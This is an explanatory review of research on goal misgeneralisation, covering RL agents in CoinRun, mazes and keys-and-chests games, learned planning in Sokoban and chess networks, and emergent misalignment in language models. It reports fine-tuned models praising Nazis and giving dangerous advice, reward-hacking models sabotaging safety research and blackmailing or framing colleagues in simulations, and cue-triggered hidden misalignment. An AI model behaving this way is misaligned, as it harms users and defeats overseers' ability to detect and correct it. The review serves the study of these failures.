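Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. The turns through a long maze may take more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favours simple networks might find the general method even if it trains on only one maze. Large networks and networks with memory have more room for such a method. Training a network to predict people might also make learned search more likely, since people make plans. But training usually improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. Limits on computing time, narrow tasks and a search procedure supplied by the designers would all make learned search less likely.

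If a network learns to search, training selects for its behaviour, not its objective. A proxy objective may be easier to learn because it requires less computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. Singh's agents benefited from a thirst penalty for much the same reason.

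Some of these proxies fail when the network gets new options. A cleaning robot that wants to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will clean the floor until it discovers that it can use the soil in a plant pot instead. Another robot might want as little matter as possible to exist, and clean well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. This robot would stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still exists afterwards, even if the house stayed the same.

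In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues said that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They relied on theoretical arguments because they expected such optimisers mainly in more advanced systems and networks were hard to inspect.

### Does training by reward make an agent want reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that it is usually a mistake to assume that an agent trained by reward has reward as its goal. In his view, reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and this process does not require the agent to value reward itself.

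Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot works out that the button delivers reward. Pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so a common reply is that it should favour agents that seek reward. Turner answers that it favours agents that seek anything correlated with reward just as strongly. If the bin is the only red object in the room, an agent that seeks red objects will get as much reward as one that seeks reward.

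Theorems show that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the most reward, but they typically require the agent to try every action in every situation again and again. This is feasible on a grid of 36 squares, but a robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that a trained agent's goal may differ from its reward, but draws a different lesson. Hubinger and colleagues treat the difference as a problem to solve once designers have found a reward that expresses what they want. Turner thinks designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise, and instead choose rewards based on the habits and goals those rewards are likely to produce in the agent.

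Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust an agent's policy directly, so it doesn't apply to the worm-hunting bird, which plans by calculating which actions will bring the most reward. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since become less confident that his argument holds for language models. Their earlier training text discusses reward, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still doubts that ordinary training will make reward their main goal.

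### Evidence that trained networks plan

Researchers can now look for planning inside a neural network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent had a memory and ran three rounds of internal computation before each move, but its designers had given it no explicit model of how its actions would change the board.

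Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's internal activity which way the agent would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the agent, rather than the probe, had worked out the future pushes.

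Together, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering the plans inside the network. This is good evidence that training can produce planning that no one programmed.

The evidence from chess is more limited. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network without the search. The strongest evidence came from positions the network solved correctly, where changing the information stored at the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A probe could also predict the player's move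 after that one. But the experiments followed only one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several, as a search would. They also used unusually complex positions, where looking ahead is most useful.

A network can look ahead correctly and still not use the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the chess engine Leela's network would have output at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output was wrong. In 97% of these, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the one it output. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move.

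Sandmann and colleagues traced many of these errors to a preference for safe play in the later layers. When they altered the network's activity to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Safe play probably serves the network well in most games, so the preference works like a proxy for winning. Here it overrode a better answer that the network had already found, so someone who had discovered only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

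These experiments support part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. The Sokoban agent forms and revises plans, and Leela's network looks ahead. Neither experiment found a network searching for ways to achieve a goal that conflicted with its training.

### Going wrong without planning

A system can pursue the wrong thing without planning. The insects that lay their eggs on roads probably respond to polarised light in a fairly fixed way, and the heating controller that reads only the hall thermometer could consist of a single rule. Hubinger and colleagues focus on networks that search because they expect search to produce coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary for the kind of danger they describe.

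Inner search widens the range of ways a system can pursue its goal. An insect with a fixed response can repeat an old mistake on a new surface, but an animal that plans can find new ways to get what it wants, as people did when they invented contraception. A planning system with the wrong goal may therefore make mistakes that nobody has seen before.

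## Experiments with trained game-playing agents

The mouse that runs to the corner was a real trained agent before it was used as an example in a proof. Langosco and colleagues trained it, along with agents for three other simple games, in what they describe as the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout. After training, they changed one thing about each game and checked whether the agent kept its skill and, if so, what it used the skill to do.

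The games were modified versions of those in Procgen, a collection in which a program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agents saw only the picture on the screen.

### A coin that was always at the end

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

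"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" names two conditions for this kind of failure. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes. Without that variety, an agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails when the level changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. CoinRun met both conditions because the coin stayed in the same position while the levels varied a great deal.

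Langosco and colleagues consider these conditions easy to meet, since almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But the conditions don't guarantee a failure, because the learning method's inductive bias may still favour the intended goal.

### Why a success rate of 59% can be a failure

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often the agent got the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels.

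An agent moving right can collect the coin without trying, because the coin often lies in its path, so this figure alone doesn't show that the agent was after the coin in most levels. To find out how often this happens, the researchers wrote a simple program that ignored the coin and moved right, jumped right or moved down and right at random. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

Training made the agent only 3.63 percentage points more likely to get the coin, and even this gain may not have come from learning to seek it. The agent had learned to avoid lava and monsters, so it probably survived long enough to run into more coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

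A fairer baseline would be an equally skilled agent that cannot see the coin. Langosco and colleagues did something like this by estimating how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agents missed it a little less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end during training, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The two papers' rates are not directly comparable because the baselines differ.

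A raw success rate can mislead in the other direction too. An agent that always headed straight for the coin but died in two levels out of five would also score about 60%, but its problem would be a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin.

### Corners, colours and keys

In the original maze game, the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the upper right corner during training and placed it at random again for the test, and the mouse went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The corner was now an imperfect proxy, because a mouse that went only there would sometimes miss the cheese. To the researchers' surprise, the mice kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

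In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The test offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem, choosing colour over shape 89% of the time in 102 trials. (The count leaves out mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.)

Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since a designer who wanted yellow things would have been pleased with the result. The agent had never seen a gem or a red line, so the experiment is best understood as showing how an agent resolves an ambiguity that its training left open.

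In the last game, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent made a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless and this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys drawn in the top corner of the screen, which showed the ones it already had.

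Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have come to value keys because it found them more often than it received a reward. The thirst penalty helped Singh's simulated agents for a similar reason.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

The test for goal misgeneralisation described earlier requires that the agent get a low reward and that some goal explain its behaviour better than an aimless rule does. Langosco and colleagues checked the second condition in a small grid where an agent can move in four directions and the only possible goals are squares. They started with a policy that had learned to get from one fixed square to another, and considered three ways it might behave when the start or the goal moved.

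| Behaviour after the change | Calculated probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Goes to the square where the goal used to be | 99.99% |
| Follows one memorised route and moves at random elsewhere | 7% |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 99.99% |

The test distinguishes a policy that pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer pursues any goal. The recorded path of the policy that goes to the old square is about eight million times as probable if the policy is seeking some square as if it is following an arbitrary rule. The test counts both the first and last policies as goal-directed, and only the first policy's low reward shows that its goal is wrong.

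This calculation requires a list of possible goals with a starting probability for each, and soon becomes impractical as environments get larger. For the video games, Langosco and colleagues watched the agents and ran further experiments instead.

The CoinRun agent might have learned either to go right or to go to the tall wall that stood beside the coin during training. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

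The agent was trained with two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. As with the chess network that found the right move and then output another, the agent's internal information was a poor guide to its behaviour.

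Langosco and colleagues present strong evidence that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but they don't claim to have excluded every goal other than "go right". That is only the best of the descriptions they tested, and it might fail to predict what the agent would do in a third kind of level.

### When the agent changes its own circumstances

In the experiments described so far, the researchers made the change that exposed the wrong goal, but an agent can also cause such a change by succeeding. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

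One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Its training contained enough information to avoid this mistake, because apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields did well in short games, so the reward gave it little incentive to learn the difference. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

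In another of their games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement brought more reward. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave trees alone when few were left. In versions where trees couldn't grow back from nothing, it drove them extinct. The agent's own improvement had changed its conditions so that chopping faster was no longer always better.

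Shah and colleagues built those two games to study the problem, but the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres came from another team's project to produce agents that learn from others. Ideally, the agent would have followed the bad partner only until the first penalty and then explored on its own.

The same kind of failure can occur without training by reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns in an arithmetic expression and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known, but in every example a question had come before the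 answer. The needless question was harmless, but researchers have since seen some harmful behaviour in fine-tuned chat models.

### How much variety prevents the failure

If an agent learns the wrong goal because training never distinguished it from the right one, a more varied training environment should help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin randomly placed in some levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels missed the coin far less often, and a larger share helped further.

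Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the share of distinguishing levels needed depends on the game, so a few are not always enough. They built three small grid games: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish that may be separated from it in the test, and a version of keys and chests. They then varied the share from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
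|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% (the smallest share tested, apart from none) |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents in the three grid games scored well in ordinary levels and poorly in distinguishing ones, where they still did well on the proxy goal. The theorem about average return had shown only that such agents could pass training, but in these experiments ordinary training produced them.

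The same experiments tested minimax regret, which trains a policy on the levels where its regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is largest. Two existing kinds of adversary were used to find those levels. One stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and presents them again, but it can only reuse levels that the ordinary generator has already produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels to create more like the ones the agent finds hard.

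Both need to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. In practice, the adversary can use the highest return the agent has achieved there as an estimate. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the true best return with a program that solved each level.

Regret-based training generally did better than ordinary training. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, ordinary training failed and every regret-based method worked. ACCEL with exact regret performed best, and it remained robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy.

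The weaker versions still learned the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were very rare, because an adversary can't repeat a level it has never found. In the main tests, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that do this, such as moving the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original training levels were distinguishing.

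The failure in keys and chests was more worrying, because ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training. In a level with ten keys and only three chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. The highest recorded return is therefore well below the best possible one, so the agent's regret is estimated to be small, and the adversary passes over the levels that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made matters worse because a biased estimate guided the choice.

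Exact regret solved this problem, but the researchers could calculate it only because the games were simple enough for a program to solve. Developers who could solve a real task this way would seldom need to train an agent for it.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need rewards in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in new places. An algorithm compared what the agent saw there with what it had seen in training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human input, got it in 65.42%.

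Asking a person which goal they meant is sensible, and it took very little effort here. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result, and two of the paper's five authors worked for Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm. According to its subtitle, the paper solves goal misgeneralisation, yet the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper doesn't give the score of an agent trained with randomly placed coins from the start, which would show how much of that shortfall was due to difficult levels.

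### Predicting a goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent will learn, which is harder than showing that it can learn the wrong one. They also trained agents in two stages with different goals, because developers usually train large AI systems in several stages.

The agents moved around small mazes and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, giving another 96 agents. To test the agents, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first. They ran 100 trials with each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects,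 some of which had a new colour or one of two new shapes.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nobody had trained them to have these preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

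Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. Of the individual features, the cross had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The stronger effect of shape seems to conflict with the earlier maze result, in which the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. Although an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. The result depends on how readily the network picks up each particular feature, so it seems too simple to say that such networks favour either shape or colour.

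Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, after training on a red cross, an agent that already valued red things learned to value crosses much less than an agent with no earlier training did.

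Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training on an object raises both values until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, every value starts at 0, and the agent learns about all features equally fast.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
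|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training needs to add only 1 more, which red and cross share equally. If the agent later chose between a green diamond and a green cross, it would prefer the diamond, although it trained most recently on a cross. Psychologists know a similar effect in animals. A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound later added to the light.

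In the full model, some features can take hold faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for every agent, and each agent's network has 4.8 million. The researchers fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They compared it with versions that ignored part of the training history. The loss below measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, and a perfect prediction would score 0.

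| Information used to predict the agent's choices | Loss | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| All training stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| None (every outcome equally likely) | 0.368 | – |

The features of every goal in an agent's history, weighted by how readily the network learns them, predicted its choices much better than its latest goal alone. Including the order of the stages improved the predictions little overall, although it mattered when the goals shared a feature. No model that adds a value for colour to a value for shape could have got the loss below 0.125 on these data, so only a different kind of model could have done much better.

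The percentages come from the same agents that the researchers used to fit the model, which usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it made little difference to the loss. When Brown and Young predicted the choices of agents they had held back, the loss rose only to 0.153. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted agents with two stages far better than chance, with a loss of 0.185 instead of 0.378. The success rate, however, drops to 79.0% if the comparison leaves out trials in which the agent reached neither object.

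These are good results for a simple model, but they come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The method also needs many similar agents to learn from, which a developer with a single very expensive system doesn't have. The goals that matter in that system may not divide neatly into features like colour and shape.

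### How much the experiments prove

One fair criticism is that the researchers chose changes that would expose a failure. In the first maze experiment, they removed the original game's variety, trained a mouse without it, and then put it back. This shows that goal misgeneralisation happens when the two conditions hold, but not how often it would happen if nobody arranged those conditions. Brown and Young's study is less open to this criticism because they tested every pair of objects instead of picking revealing ones. But most of those pairs had no right answer, so the study measures how agents extend their goals, not how often they go wrong.

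Another weakness is in the definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but never say how low a "low reward" must be. Shah and colleagues don't set a formal standard either, although in two of their examples they show the score of an agent that acts at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best possible return.

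How badly an agent has failed can depend on what it is compared with. The CoinRun agent does much worse than an agent that always gets the coin, and about as well as a program that ignores the coin. But it does much better than no agent at all, since no coins would then be collected. Marklund and colleagues propose using this last comparison to distinguish harmful agents from those that are merely less useful than they could be. By that standard, the agents that went to the wrong corner or collected too many keys did no harm, but the agent with the misleading partner did, because its reward fell below the zero it would have got by doing nothing.

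To measure how serious a harm is, Marklund and colleagues compare two values. The first, V₀, is the value of what would happen without the agent. The second, V₁, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, as if random blocks replaced a city that someone had built in the computer game Minecraft. An outcome with value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

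V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁)

In the paper's grid example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V₁ is 0, so an outcome worth 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. The scale only makes sense if there is something to lose. In CoinRun and the mazes, nothing of value exists before the agent starts, so an agent with the wrong goal can waste an opportunity but can't destroy anything. The tree-chopping game comes closest to a real loss because the agent destroys a forest that already existed, but it is still rewarded only for the trees it chops down.

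## Experiments with language models

A game-playing agent usually learns from one reward in one kind of world, but a language model is trained in stages. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or by reward, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Users then give it tasks in words. Its circumstances change if it receives questions unlike its fine-tuning examples, gets tools to act with, detects that it is being tested, or works on one task for a very long time.

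If a model's behaviour gets worse after such a change, a wrong goal is only one possible explanation. The model may have taken on a different persona, the character in which it answers. It may have misread the situation, for example by treating a real request as fiction. Or it may be inconsistent, saying one thing and doing another. Most experiments measure behaviour, so they often leave more than one of these explanations open.

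### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much worse behaviour on other subjects.

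The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked those eight because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate also depended on the question's format, rising from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

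Two control experiments help to explain the result. In one, the model was trained on secure answers to the same requests and did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, it was trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. That model also behaved well on the general questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request gives an innocent reason for writing insecure code, whereas secretly giving it to a trusting user implies bad intentions.

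Emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

The bad behaviour spread surprisingly far. The training examples were bad, so this is not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, which requires correct training.

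### How well the result has held up

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. For example, when a user needed money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

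Wang and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 openly available models, training each one twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so they counted emergent misalignment only when insecure code did significantly more damage than secure code. Two large models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed it both times. Three models showed it once, and the other seven never did.

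The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. This is useful to developers who know what to look for. But the title "Overtrained, Not Misaligned" goes too far. Equally long training on secure code did less damage, so the content of the training mattered as well as its length.

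Small models have given weaker results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning two small models on three kinds of bad advice. Only one of the six combinations of model and advice produced much misalignment, which appeared in 18% of answers. The training data also included ordinary chat, which probably suppressed the effect, according to the paper.

The effect also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answers to that question will be afterwards. The outcome therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learned earlier.

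### A different character

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see how the model's answers changed.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment, and the most powerful seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The retrained versions of o3-mini sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

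Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

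This evidence fits a change of persona better than a change of goal. Recommending a bank robbery in one conversation and praising Nazis in another doesn't obviously serve any one goal, but a stock villain might do both. The change can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on their tests.

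A persona can still do damage if the model can act. A model that is playing a villain and has access to someone's email could send a threat, even without a long-term plan.

### Asking for bad behaviour in order to prevent it

Suppose developers want to teach a model to write in capital letters, but all their examples are also in Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When they removed the instruction and tested the model on new questions, it answered in English, often in capitals.

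This technique, called inoculation prompting, asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. Tan and colleagues think it works because training changes a model more when it predicts the examples poorly. An instruction to speak Spanish makes the Spanish predictable, so most of what remains to learn is the capital letters. Similarly, in Brown and Young's experiments, maze agents that already valued red learned less about crosses when they trained on a red cross.

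The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was much less likely to become misaligned on other subjects. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

The instruction has to describe the problem. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors worked, but a similar instruction telling it only that it wrote code did not. Tan and colleagues think the legitimate requests in the original control experiment worked the same way, by explaining why the code was insecure.

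A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) supports this account. In one experiment, training favoured answers that were both playful and brief, but the researchers wanted only playfulness. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it would have otherwise, but hardly any briefer. The researchers also found that how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that instruction.

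Inoculation also helps when the training examples don't seem bad, which is harder to explain. Tan and colleagues found some emergent misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They reduced the effect by telling the model that it was malicious. They suggest that the model somehow associates these answers with ill intent, but that is still a guess.

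### When a model learns to cheat

Researchers wrote the bad examples in these experiments, but a model can also discover bad behaviour while being trained by reward. One such behaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a program might recognise the test questions and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

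In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that could be hacked. The models that learned to cheat also did things they had not been rewarded for, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although they still cheated.

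Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated workplaces. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but scored about as well in the simulations as models that had never learned to cheat. As a further control, the researchers trained models on a corrected version of the coding problems, which did not make them more willing to blackmail or frame anyone.

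Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment.

Cheating probably spreads to other bad behaviour because the text a model first learned from links the two. If training rewards cheating, the model becomes more like the sort of character who cheats. Permission to cheat weakens that link, so a model can cheat where it is allowed to without behaving badly elsewhere.

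### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

Fine-tuning may leave some bad behaviour in place but confine it to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but some of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

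The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in training, and when they trained on such conversations after the insecure code. The cue in these tests was an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
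| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the third row, further training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment, even when the cue was present. Mixing good and bad examples from the start was much less effective, but the ordinary tests could not detect the difference. The chat data that made the small models in *Activation Oracles* look safe may therefore have hidden some misalignment.

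The last row qualifies the result of the control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4.1 trained on code for teaching purposes behaved well except when a question came with a similar note about preparing materials for a class. The note had much less effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

An inoculation prompt can also become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues used one while training GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had the same effect, apparently because it shared words with the original prompt.

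Unlike the models in these experiments, Anthropic's models trained on their own answers, which included written reasoning. Both differences probably reduce conditional misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers to a different task, the inoculation prompt later brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test training by reward, so it is unclear how much conditional misalignment Anthropic's method leaves.

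Tests that resemble ordinary conversation can easily miss such behaviour. A few questions about fishing are enough to find the problem in the recipe model, but a tester who didn't know about the poisoned fish would have little reason to ask them.

### From chat to work with tools

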